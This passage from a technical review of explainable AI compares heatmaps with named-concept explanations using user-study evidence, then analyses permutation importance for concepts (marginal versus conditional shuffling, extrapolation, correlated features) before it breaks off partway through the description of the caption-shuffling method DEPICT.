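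Some of the heatmaps did mark the wrong evidence the model relied on, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to benefit, a clinician had to notice that the marked area was bone, connect bone density with age, and conclude that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia. A clinician given the sentence "this model relies on the patient being over 80" could skip all of these steps. No group in the trial received such a sentence, so the result is evidence against heatmaps but doesn't show that named concepts work better.

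Later medical studies support the same conclusion, though most are small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 used heatmaps or similar scores for parts of the input, and only six used concepts. Clinicians often rated heatmaps as clear and trustworthy, but their diagnoses rarely improved. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

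The concept-based studies in the review look better. Ten radiologists who used heatmaps to look for prostate lesions rated the heatmaps poorly, while seven radiologists who used interactive concept-based explanations for the same kind of task reported better understanding and scored lesions more accurately. Five gastroenterologists preferred concepts to heatmaps. In the largest of these studies, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged concept-based explanations of ultrasound images useful in about three-quarters of cases. However, usefulness ratings are the same kind of evidence that made heatmaps look good. In another study, explanations based on concept scores and typical examples raised six clinicians' confidence in the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies at high risk of bias, including every study with fewer than ten clinicians.

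In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether people without medical or technical training could reason with concepts. They recruited 125 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of scenes. Three groups received explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each photograph, these participants ticked the concepts they could see, which updated the on-screen scores of four possible classes. If "bed" had a weight of 4.2 for "bedroom", ticking it added 4.2 to the score for "bedroom". A fourth group saw no concepts. Instead, they saw ten example images for each class that the classifier had given that label.

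| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted correctly | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| 10 example images per class | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking the right concepts would give the classifier's own answer, so someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the shortfall therefore came from people missing concepts or ticking ones that were absent. The seven-point advantage over example images may be chance. The standard deviations were 23.9 points for the 8-concept group and 30.2 for the example group, so if the four groups were about equal in size, two equally good explanations could easily differ by that much.

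Ramaswamy and colleagues also chose example images rather than heatmaps for the comparison, because people in an earlier study had preferred them. That preference doesn't establish that example images help people predict a model better than heatmaps do, so the study doesn't show how heatmaps would have compared.

Reading a ranking is easier than this task in one respect, because someone told that a classifier relies mostly on chairs, then on tables, doesn't have to find chairs in a photograph. But a ranking describes a whole dataset, and Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, found that such global explanations can be of little use for individual images. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time with no explanation, and 65% of the time when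 they saw how much six concepts, such as "striped" and "horse shape", mattered for zebras in general. Those who also saw the concepts' scores for each image were right 82% of the time.

The test was hard for global explanations because many of the images were borderline cases, including a cross between a donkey and a zebra. Knowing that stripes matter in general is not enough to predict how a network will classify a half-striped animal. A fairer test would ask people to choose between two classifiers or to spot a biased one. Still, the 82% came from using named concepts to explain single images, which a dataset-level ranking does not do.

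In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five candidate concepts, each illustrated with typical examples. Their method starts from phrases such as "yellow beak" and keeps those that a separate model can find in the images. People chose correctly 72.13% of the time with its concepts, against 58.47% for ACE, which groups image segments without starting from words, and 34.32% for MCD, another method that discovers concepts automatically. Guessing would give 20%. Starting from words seems to produce concepts that people can recognise, but the three methods also differ in other ways, and the study did not include ordinary heatmaps.

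*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) measured whether concepts improve people's decisions. In the first of two studies, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. They were right 76% of the time alone, 81% with a model's answer, and 83% when they also saw which of six concepts, such as "time pressure", the model had detected. The two-point difference between seeing the concepts and seeing only the answer could be chance. But when the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only its answer. In the JAMA trial, heatmaps did not protect clinicians from a model's errors in this way.

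The first study used emails rather than photographs, and the gap it found only just reached statistical significance. In the second study, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart in photographs. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts improve decisions only when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively try out changes to them.

In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) criticize both heatmaps and verbal explanations. A heatmap marks a region but doesn't identify what matters about it, and a phrase such as "brow raised" doesn't show where the brow is or how the model represented it. Their system predicts named concepts, locates them, and draws a simple sketch of the relevant lines. People interpreted the sketches of facial expressions faster than heatmaps. Because the sketches depend on named concepts, this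 result is better evidence for combining words with pictures than for abandoning words.

There is fairly strong evidence that heatmaps seldom improve decisions, and suggestive evidence that named concepts do better. Concepts seem to work best in short lists, when people can recognise them and connect them to the image.

### One unit across many images

Assigning importance to named concepts allows it to be added up over a dataset, an advantage that does not depend on how well people read the result. Schrouff and colleagues note that a pixel's importance belongs to one image, so averaging heatmaps cannot show which pixels matter in general. A husky's eyes may be at the top left of one photograph and in the centre of the next. The average of the two heatmaps would be a blur, but the concept "blue eyes" applies to both photographs.

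Elisha and colleagues use this to turn local explanations into global ones. For each image x of a class, their method makes a map m whose value at position (i, j) reflects how much a concept there contributed to the prediction. They then compute

G = (1/n) Σₓ Σᵢⱼ m(x, i, j),

where n is the number of images. If the values for "blue eyes" add up to 0.6 in one photograph of a husky, 0.3 in a second and 0 in a third, where the eyes are shut, the concept's global importance is 0.3. It makes no difference where the eyes were.

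Comparing concepts across images requires scores on a common scale as well as shared names. The method of Schrouff and colleagues improves on the concept-vector score described earlier, which counts the share of images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards a concept. That count treats a rise from 0.90 to 0.92 the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. To see whether this matters, they trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in images where the bars were red or green at random. The network was right on every test image, so colour played no part in its success, yet the count marked colour as significant in two of the network's three layers.

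Their replacement measures how much of a prediction comes from the concept. In one version, they subtract the concept vector v from an image's activations a and record the change in the class score h:

h(a) − h(a − λv),

where λ sets how much of the concept to remove. Averaging these changes gives a global score that reflects their size. For the network that detects orientation, the new method gave colour a score near zero and orientation a score near plus or minus one half, depending on the direction of the bar.

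The same word can also lead to different measurements. Ramaswamy and colleagues made concept vectors for 32 concepts from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20K and Pascal, using the same network. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for a concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine below 0.1. For "rock" the cosine was −0.024. Two analysts reporting a network's sensitivity to rocks could therefore be describing almost unrelated directions. A wide layer has many directions that separate pictures with rocks from pictures without them, and the example photographs determine which one becomes the concept vector.

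Caption editing avoids this problem because it needs no concept vector, but two other problems remain. One is that a word may cover several visual patterns. "Chair", for example, covers both dining chairs and swivel chairs, which ADE20K labels separately. If a classifier responds only to dining chairs, the overall result for "chair" averages a strong effect from dining chairs with no effect from swivel chairs.

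The total also depends on how often the concept occurs. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20K's. If removing the dog from each photograph that contains one lowers a classifier's score by 0.1, the average drop over all photographs is 0.012 on Pascal and 0.0005 on ADE20K, a 24-fold difference for the same classifier. Importance added up in this way therefore describes a classifier on one dataset.

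### Testing a claim by editing text

Many concept-based explanations rest on correlations. In one example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, a formula with 37 concepts explains why a scene classifier labels a photograph "bedroom". It adds 4.2 for a bed and 1.3 for sky, and subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table. They fitted these weights to match the classifier's predictions, using the objects people had labelled in a set of photographs. The weight for sky might mean that the classifier responds to sky, or only that the bedroom photographs often showed sky through a window and the classifier ignores it.

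To separate these explanations, an analyst can add "sky" to some captions and delete it from others, generate new pictures, and see whether the classifier's predictions change. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest almost the same test as future work, in which researchers would generate images with and without a concept and observe the model's output. Jabbour and colleagues later put a dataset-wide version into practice by shuffling concepts across captions.

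Researchers can also test heatmaps by editing pixels. Elisha and colleagues blank out the region in which they have located a concept, and calculate the relative fall in the predicted probability:

w = (p − p′) / p,

where p is the probability before the change and p′ the probability after it. If blanking out a husky's eyes lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.8 to 0.6, then w is 0.25. But the classifier now faces a dog with a hole in its face, unlike anything in its training data, and part of the drop may be a reaction to the hole. Nor is there any region to blank out for "over sixty" in a chest X-ray. A generated picture of an older patient has no hole, and the edit to the caption takes one word.

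People can also edit the concepts that a concept bottleneck model has detected, as with the "chair" value described earlier. In Bogani and colleagues' email study, participants mainly edited concepts that the model had detected incorrectly. But such editing works only for models built with a concept layer.

This premise holds, with the qualification that editing a caption is easier than editing a picture in a controlled way. The generator still has to make the edit without changing the rest of the picture. Researchers can check both, and they have to withdraw a claim that fails the test, however intuitive it looked. The case for caption editing does not depend on the user studies. Even if people found heatmaps just as easy to read, an analyst would still have reason to want a statement about chairs that an experiment could prove wrong.

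### What the list leaves out

Whoever makes the list of concepts decides what an explanation can mention. In most methods, the list comes from whatever labelled photographs are available. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of these photographs, which they call a probe dataset, affects the explanation. They applied each of several methods to one scene classifier trained on Places365, first with the 19,733 photographs of ADE20K and then with the 10,103 photographs of Pascal.

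Network Dissection labels each neuron with the concept that activates it most. Of 123 neurons labeled using both the ADE20K and Pascal datasets, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labeled a pool table detector using ADE20K and a horse detector using Pascal. Neuron 384 was labeled a washing machine detector using one dataset and a bicycle detector using the other. Both labels might be correct if a neuron responds to more than one thing, but this does not explain most cases, because the concept from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold on the other.

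Explanations of whole classes changed too. The table lists the concepts with the largest weights for four types of scene.

| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Conference room | swivel chair, table, microphone, chair, document | bench, napkin, plate, candle, table |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
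| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

The classifier was the same in both columns. An analyst who wanted to know whether it relies on chairs to recognise a legislative chamber would conclude that it does from the ADE20K explanation, but would see no sign of this in the Pascal one. In the Pascal explanation of a hockey arena, "plaything" and "road" were probably the closest available matches for whatever the classifier responded to. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, but add that this is hard to do because few large datasets have concept labels.

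The classifier may not use a concept even if it is on the list. Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises the bathtub and infers the bathroom from it. If so, bathtubs should be easier to recognise than bathrooms. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple models to detect each concept from a standard network's activations. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, which is high when pictures that contain the concept rank above those that do not. They adjusted the scores for how rare each concept is, so that guessing gives about 0.3% for scenes and 0.5% for birds.

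Most concepts were much harder to learn than the classes they explained. The median score was 7.6% for concepts used to explain scenes and 37.5% for the scenes themselves. For birds, the medians were 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts with the most weight in its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The same was true of "kitchen", whose explanation included stoves and refrigerators. All ten scenes examined in detail had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene.

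Ramaswamy and colleagues go somewhat too far in arguing that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. Several weak signals together can be more reliable than any one of them, so a network might identify bathrooms from faint evidence of toilets, tiles and taps without detecting any of them well. The comparison also favours the scenes, because their scores come from a full network trained to recognise them, while the concepts had only a simple model on top of a network trained for something else. Still, the results undermine the idea that a classifier first identifies objects and then infers the scene from them.

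Caption editing does not require the network to have a "bathtub" detector. But if bathtubs are hard to learn, a concept classifier cannot reliably check whether editing the caption removed them from the generated pictures.

Omissions are harder to deal with, because a ranking doesn't show what is missing. For example, a classifier of dining rooms might rely mainly on chandeliers, while the analyst's list contains only tables, chairs and beds. Shuffling tables lowers the AUROC by 0.06, chairs by 0.04 and beds by 0.01, so the analyst reports that tables matter most. Shuffling chandeliers would have lowered it by 0.20, but the analyst didn't test them, and the other three numbers would be the same for a classifier that ignored chandeliers. If chandeliers usually hang over tables in the generated pictures, the drop for tables will also include part of the chandeliers' effect.

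The generated pictures can give a partial warning that the captions omit an object the classifier relies on. If the captions mention only tables, chairs and beds, the generator has no instruction about chandeliers and may put them in the wrong rooms. A classifier that relies on chandeliers would then do worse on the generated pictures than on real photographs, before any shuffling. But poor image quality could produce the same gap, and the gap would not show which word is missing.

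Some participants in the zebra study doubted whether the six concepts covered everything relevant, and wondered what to make of an image for which every concept scored zero. Schrouff and colleagues think this may explain why their explanations helped little on images the network got wrong, where accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%.

A longer list does not necessarily help. Elisha and colleagues normally keep a phrase if it appears in at least 15% of a class's images and the concepts meet a 20% threshold for coverage of the object. When they raised both thresholds to 40%, only 1,022 concepts remained, and the score on the insertion test described earlier fell from about 59 to 57.4. When they lowered the thresholds to 5% and 10%, the list grew to 5,835 concepts, but the score fell to 56.8 because many of the additions were noise. Any list of words will also omit patterns that people can see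 but struggle to name, and *FaCT* (2025) shows its survey participants one such pattern.

### How much of the argument survives

Readers prefer explanations with few concepts, but a complete explanation may require many. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The labelled collection that ADE20K and Pascal come from has about 1,200 concepts, and even those might not include what the classifier used. An analyst can reduce this conflict by testing many concepts and showing only the highest-ranked ones, but somebody still has to think of each concept first, unless an agent searches for candidates without a fixed list.

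A ranking can show how the listed concepts compare on one dataset, if the edits work. But its top entry may matter less than something nobody listed, so the claim that a ranking shows what a classifier relies on is too strong.

For chest X-rays, Jabbour and colleagues can shuffle only some of the concepts that a classifier might use, so they give up on a full ranking and ask whether the classifier relies on a particular one, such as age. This narrower question avoids much of the difficulty because it does not require a complete list of concepts. However, someone must first suspect age, and there must be images in which age changes while the signs of disease stay the same. A hospital that tested the JAMA trial's age-biased model for reliance on age could have learned of the problem before any clinician saw a heatmap, but one that tested only for reliance on sex might have found nothing wrong.

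## What shuffling a feature measures

The hospital can measure how much a classifier relies on age by shuffling the age column, as described earlier. This is a standard method for data in a table, called permutation importance. The result depends on how common the feature is, which performance measure the analyst picks, and how the feature varies with other features. All of this also applies to concepts in pictures, but it is easier to see in a table.

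### Shuffling one column

Suppose each row of a table describes a room. Three columns record whether the room has a chair, a table and a bed, and a label records whether it is a dining room. The analyst runs a trained classifier on the rows and records its performance, M₀. Next, the analyst shuffles the chair column, so that every room keeps its label and its other values but gets the chair value of a randomly chosen room. The same classifier, without any retraining, makes its predictions again, and its performance is now M₁. After R separate shuffles, the importance of chairs is

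M₀ − (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_R)/R.

Shuffling doesn't change how many chairs the column contains, so any fall in performance comes from breaking the link between each chair value and the rest of its row, including the label.

Suppose four rooms have chair values 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first two are dining rooms. A classifier that predicts "dining room" whenever there is a chair is 100% accurate. If shuffling changes the chair column to 1, 0, 1, 0, accuracy falls to 50%. A shuffle can also restore the original order, which leaves accuracy at 100%, or reverse it, which lowers accuracy to 0%. The average over all possible orders is 50%. Analysts repeat the shuffle because a single one can mislead, especially in a small table.

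The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the rows, and Breiman shuffled the column's values among the rows that the tree had not seen. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici extended the idea to any kind of model by changing the inputs to the finished model. They call their measure model reliance.

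Instead of shuffling at random, they combine every room with the chair value of every other room. Let xᵢ be the chair value of room i, zᵢ its other features, yᵢ its label, and L the loss, a penalty for a wrong prediction. With n rooms,

e_orig = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, zᵢ)),

e_switch = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} L(yⱼ, f(xᵢ, zⱼ)),

and model reliance is e_switch / e_orig. A value of 1 means that switching chairs makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the average loss. The ratio can even drop below 1. This happens, for example, if a classifier treats chairs as evidence against a dining room when they are evidence for one, because scrambling the chairs then improves its predictions.

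The four rooms form 12 ordered pairs, and 8 of them give a wrong answer, so e_switch is 2/3. Random shuffling gave an average error of 1/2 because a room sometimes got its own value back. Fisher and colleagues show that leaving out these self-matches makes the estimate unbiased, but the correction makes little difference in a large table. With 1,000 rooms, half of them dining rooms, it raises the error from 50% to 50.05%.

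The four-room classifier makes no errors before shuffling, so its ratio would divide by zero. The difference e_switch − e_orig avoids this problem. Within a single classifier, features rank the same by ratio as by difference, because e_orig is the same for every feature. When two classifiers are compared, the order can depend on which measure is used. If shuffling raises one classifier's error from 1% to 5% and another's from 20% to 30%, the first has the larger ratio and the second has the larger difference.

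### Common and rare concepts

Shuffling changes fewer values when a concept is rare. Let p be the share of rooms that have the concept. A room with the concept gets a 0 with probability 1 − p, and a room without it gets a 1 with probability p. The share of values that change is therefore about

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is 50% when p = 0.5, but only 9.5% when p = 0.05.

Now suppose the label always equals the concept's value, and the classifier outputs that value. Accuracy starts at 100%, and each value that shuffling changes causes one error. Shuffling lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points for the common concept and by 9.5 points for the rare one, even though the classifier relies completely on the concept in both cases.

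Shuffling lowers the AUROC from 1 to about 0.5 whether the concept is common or rare. After the shuffle, rooms with the label are no more likely than other rooms to have a 1, so the classifier ranks them no better than chance. However, the AUROC can vary more between shuffles when few rooms have the label. If only one of 20 rooms has it, a shuffle gives an AUROC of 1 one time in 20 and about 0.47 the rest of the time.

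The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A scene classifier might have separate scores for "bedroom", which applies to half of the photographs, and "bathroom", which applies to 5%. It recognises bathrooms by the bathtub alone. Its "bedroom" score depends on whether there is a bed in 40% of photographs, split evenly between bedrooms and other rooms, and it classifies the rest correctly from other clues.

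| Shuffled concept | Fall in accuracy for its label | Fall in AUROC for its label |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 20 points | 0.20 |
| Bathtub | 9.5 points | 0.50 |

Beds matter about twice as much as bathtubs when measured by accuracy, but less than half as much when measured by AUROC. Accuracy reflects how many predictions in the collection depend on the concept, whereas AUROC gives the few bathrooms as much weight as the many other rooms. Analysts who care about rare cases, as doctors often do, therefore have a reason to prefer AUROC.

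Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, derive a more general formula for features with any number of categories. They assume squared error and the best possible predictor, which gives the expected value of the label for each combination of features. Its permutation importance is

Σₓ Σ_{x*≠x} pₓ pₓ* D(x, x*),

where pₓ is the share of examples with value x, and D(x, x*) is the average squared change in the prediction when x* replaces x. For a yes/no concept that equals the label, D is 1 and the formula gives 2p(1 − p) again. A feature with ten equally common values changes in 90% of rows, so it can score higher than a yes/no concept just because it has more values.

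The formula also assigns no importance to a feature that never varies. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment that every patient receives. Shuffling it changes nothing, so model reliance is 1 however much the model's prediction would change for an untreated patient. Likewise, if every room in a collection has a chair, a classifier that uses only chairs would appear not to use them.

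### Concepts that usually occur together

Shuffling one column also breaks its link with the other columns. Suppose half of all rooms have a couch, half have a television, and 90% have both or neither. After an analyst shuffles the couch column, all four combinations of couch and television are about equally common.

| The room has | Before shuffling | After shuffling couches |
|---|---|---|
| Couch and television | 45% | 25% |
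| Neither | 45% | 25% |
| Couch only | 5% | 25% |
| Television only | 5% | 25% |

The share of mismatched rooms, which have one object but not the other, rises from 10% in the original collection to 50% in the test.

Suppose a classifier detects couches and is always right when a room has both a couch and a television, or neither. Rooms with only one of the two were rare in its training data, and in these mismatched rooms its prediction matches the couch 60% of the time and the television 40% of the time. If 10% of rooms are mismatched, its accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60% = 96%. Shuffling the televisions makes half of the rooms mismatched, so accuracy falls to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. Televisions therefore get an importance of 16 points, although a television adds no information about the label once the couch is known.

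Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, object to shuffling because, when features depend on one another, it forces a model to extrapolate, or make predictions for inputs unlike anything in its training data. In their example, a model uses both pregnancy and gender, and shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The importance score then depends heavily on predictions that have little or no basis in the training data.

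Hooker and Mentch tested this with artificial data in which they knew how much each feature mattered. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. When all ten features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked these two above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9. The linear models still ranked everything correctly.

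Correlation alone therefore does not distort the ranking. A linear model extrapolates along a straight line, which matched the true relationship in this experiment. Flexible models make different kinds of errors when they extrapolate. In a simpler test, the outcome depended only on feature 1, which was correlated with feature 2. The forest had few training examples near combinations of values that broke this correlation, so its trees averaged over distant examples and its predictions began to vary with feature 2. Shuffling feature 2 then raised the error, which made the feature look important. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data differed from one another in their predictions for those combinations.

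In another version, Hooker and Mentch gave features 1 and 2 a weight of only 0.8, so they should have ranked below features 3 to 5. Larger samples eliminated the excess importance when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, and some remained at 5,000 examples.

How far the objection applies to couches and televisions depends on how many training rooms had one without the other. If 5% of 100,000 training rooms had only a couch, the classifier would have 5,000 examples, possibly enough to learn from, but it would have none if the two always occurred together. We can't infer this number from frequencies in the test collection, because the training data may include many such rooms that the test collection lacks.

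### The classifier or the world

The 16 points for televisions are misleading as a fact about couches, but they correctly describe the classifier, which does rely on the television in some rooms. The main reply to the extrapolation objection is that a description of a model should include its mistakes. Zhu and Apley (2025) take this view in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. They argue that an importance measure can only be expected to interpret the model accurately, and that if the model is poor, the fault lies with the model.

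The two aims differ because equally accurate models can rely on different features. Suppose half of the rooms are living rooms, and couches and televisions each identify them with 95% accuracy but fail in different rooms. If one classifier uses only couches and another only televisions, shuffling couches lowers the accuracy of the first by 45 points and leaves the second unchanged. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model, a range they call model class reliance. Unlike the reliance of one model, which indicates how much that model uses couches, this range indicates how much a good model has to use them.

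*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case. A model predicts the outcome as x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and neither is related to the outcome. The prediction is always zero until x₁ is shuffled, which raises the average squared error from 1 to 3. This increase shows that the model's accuracy depends on x₁ and x₂ being equal, which an engineer would want to know before somebody replaced one of two identical sensors. But it would be wrong to conclude that x₁ helps to predict the outcome.

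Ewald and colleagues also saw this in a linear model with interactions, which they fitted to 7,000 examples that included two nearly identical, irrelevant features. The fitted model contained the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which had almost no effect on ordinary data but made both features look important after shuffling.

The reply is strongest when the unusual combinations could really occur. A room with a couch and no television is possible, and a classifier may be used on many such rooms in a new country or a different kind of building. But pregnant men are impossible in a table that records only biological sex, so a model's errors on them harm nobody. Even for possible combinations, predictions far from the training data can be partly accidental. The disagreement among Hooker and Mentch's neural networks suggests that retraining the same classifier from a different random start could give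 a different score. The original score would still be true of the classifier the analyst tested, but it might not hold after an update that retrains the classifier.

Zhu and Apley also aim to describe the model, but want to avoid extrapolation. Their method measures how predictions respond to small changes in a feature near real examples, then adds up the responses along paths through the data. This suits continuous features such as temperature. For a yes/no concept, the smallest possible change is from absent to present, so the method offers little protection against testing the model on a room that has no close match in the data.

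### Shuffling within matching groups

Conditional permutation, the usual alternative, shuffles a feature only among examples that match on the other features. To test couches, the analyst would shuffle the couch values separately within the rooms that have televisions and the rooms that don't. The formula of Fisher and colleagues switches values between rooms i and j only when zᵢ = zⱼ, and weights each group by its share of the data. Dividing the resulting loss by e_orig gives conditional model reliance. Ordinary permutation is also called marginal permutation because it draws new values from the feature's overall, or marginal, distribution.

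The repair works well for couches and televisions. Among rooms with a television, 90% have a couch both before and after the shuffle, so the share of mismatched rooms stays at 10%. The table shows the results for the couch detector that sometimes follows the television.

| Shuffled concept | Fall in accuracy, ordinary permutation | Fall in accuracy, conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 30 points | 10.8 points |
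| Television | 16 points | 0 points |

Conditional permutation swaps televisions between rooms without making mismatched rooms any more common, so the classifier makes as many mistakes as before and televisions score zero. That score correctly reflects that a television adds no information about the label once the couch is known, but it doesn't reflect that the classifier uses televisions.

Conditional permutation can also give couches a low score when a classifier relies on them entirely. If a perfect detector uses only couches and ignores televisions, ordinary permutation changes half of the couch values and lowers its accuracy by 50 points. Conditional permutation changes only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the values, so accuracy falls by 18 points. If couches and televisions were both present or both absent in 99% of rooms, accuracy would fall by about 2 points, and if this were true of every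 room, it would not fall at all.

Zhu and Apley show the same effect in a linear model. If two features have a correlation of ρ, their conditional importance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². Couches and televisions have a correlation of 0.8, and 1 − 0.8² is 0.36, which is the ratio of 18 to 50. An important feature that is strongly correlated with another can therefore rank below a trivial feature that is not. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this problem, which they call the compensation effect, and suggest checking for it by removing pairs of features together and retraining the model.

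Conditional permutation also needs matching examples. With ten yes/no concepts, testing one means matching rooms on the other nine, which can occur in 512 combinations. A collection of 1,000 rooms would average about two per combination, and many rooms would have no match. Analysts can estimate the missing values with a second model, but the importance score then depends on that model too. They can also match on only a few chosen features. *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring importance (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), includes this compromise under the name relative feature importance. For example, an analyst could match rooms on television but not on wallpaper, and so rule out only the combinations that seem implausible.

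Hooker and Mentch also recommend retraining the model without the feature, or after shuffling it. On hourly records of bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under Breiman's method but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest, presumably because the new forest could get much of the same information from other columns. But Fisher and colleagues point out that retraining compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on temperature. Retraining is also of little use to a hospital that has bought a finished classifier.

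### Marginal or conditional importance

A feature has marginal importance if it tells us something about the label on its own, and conditional importance if it adds information once the other features are known. Televisions have only marginal importance for detecting couches. Ordinary permutation might seem to measure marginal importance because it draws a feature's new values from the marginal distribution.

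Ewald and colleagues connect ordinary permutation with marginal importance and conclude that it is unsuitable for studying conditional importance. They note that a non-zero score does not imply that a feature and the label are related unless the feature is independent of the other features among examples with the same label. They consider such independence assumptions unrealistic for most data.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that ordinary permutation targets conditional importance. They reason that the best possible predictor does not use a feature that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling that feature leaves the predictions unchanged and its importance is zero. They also prove that, under standard assumptions about the data and the loss, a feature that does add something has an importance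 above zero. In their view, the model has already filtered out the redundant features during training, before any shuffling.

The perfect couch detector supports them. The presence of a television matches the label in 90% of rooms, so a measure of marginal importance should give televisions a high score. Shuffling the television feature has no effect on the detector, so its permutation importance is zero.

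An example from Ewald and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Two features are independent coin flips, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither feature alone gives any information about the label, so neither has marginal importance. Yet shuffling either one reduces a perfect model to guessing. Ewald and colleagues use the example to show that independence between features is not enough to justify reading permutation importance as marginal importance. It also shows that permutation importance can detect a purely conditional relationship.

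The argument is weaker for the models people have in practice. The couch detector that follows the television in some mismatched rooms is not the best possible predictor, and televisions score 16 points. To address this, Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that a model's response to useless features fades as its training data grows, and their experiments with several kinds of model support this assumption. They also exclude features that are exact functions of others, which rules out the example with x₁ − x₂. But the trained linear model with two nearly identical features shows that 7,000 examples may not be enough for the response to disappear.

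Both sides' main theorems concern whether importance is zero, but a ranking also depends on how large it is. For the perfect detector, televisions have zero importance under both ordinary and conditional permutation, while couches have an importance of 50 points under ordinary permutation and 18 under conditional. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that the two methods estimate different quantities and can rank features differently. In simulations by Khan and colleagues, correlation between features did not change any feature's true ordinary importance, but high correlation biased the estimates from trained models because the models extrapolated badly.

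Later papers have not settled the matter. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026), which Thirion also co-wrote, describes permutation importance as a heuristic that does not converge to a meaningful quantity as data grows. That is hard to reconcile with giving it a well-defined conditional target. Burk and colleagues, four of whom worked on the 2024 guide, still warn that ordinary permutation can mislead when features are correlated. But they also write that importance scores measure reliance under a particular way of changing the data, not statistical dependence in general.

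They distinguish between a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a training method, and to the process that produced the data. Most of the dispute concerns the data-producing process, where a feature's importance should not depend on one model's flaws. A hospital that wants to know whether its own classifier relies on age is asking about one fitted model, including its flaws. Ordinary permutation fits that question better, since conditional permutation could give age a score near zero just because other features reveal it.

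## Shuffling a concept across captions

Jabbour and colleagues apply ordinary permutation to pictures by way of their captions. They call the method DEPICT, short for diffusion-enabled permutation importance.

### The procedure

The analyst starts with N photographs, a label yᵢ for each photograph, the classifier f and an image generator g. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the concepts in each photograph. The list for photograph i is cᵢ, a row of zeros and ones that also has a written form, the caption.
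2. Generate a picture g(cᵢ) from every caption, run the classifier on these pictures and record its performance, a′.
3. Pick one concept, the jth entry in the row, and shuffle its values across the captions. Every other entry stays where it was, and so does every label. Caption i is now cᵢʲ.
4. Generate a new set of pictures from the shuffled captions and record the classifier's performance on them, aⱼ.
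5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 P times and average the drops, a′ − aⱼ.
6. Do the same for the other concepts, and rank them by average drop.

In symbols, the two performances are

a′ = (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(g(cᵢ))) and aⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(g(cᵢʲ))),

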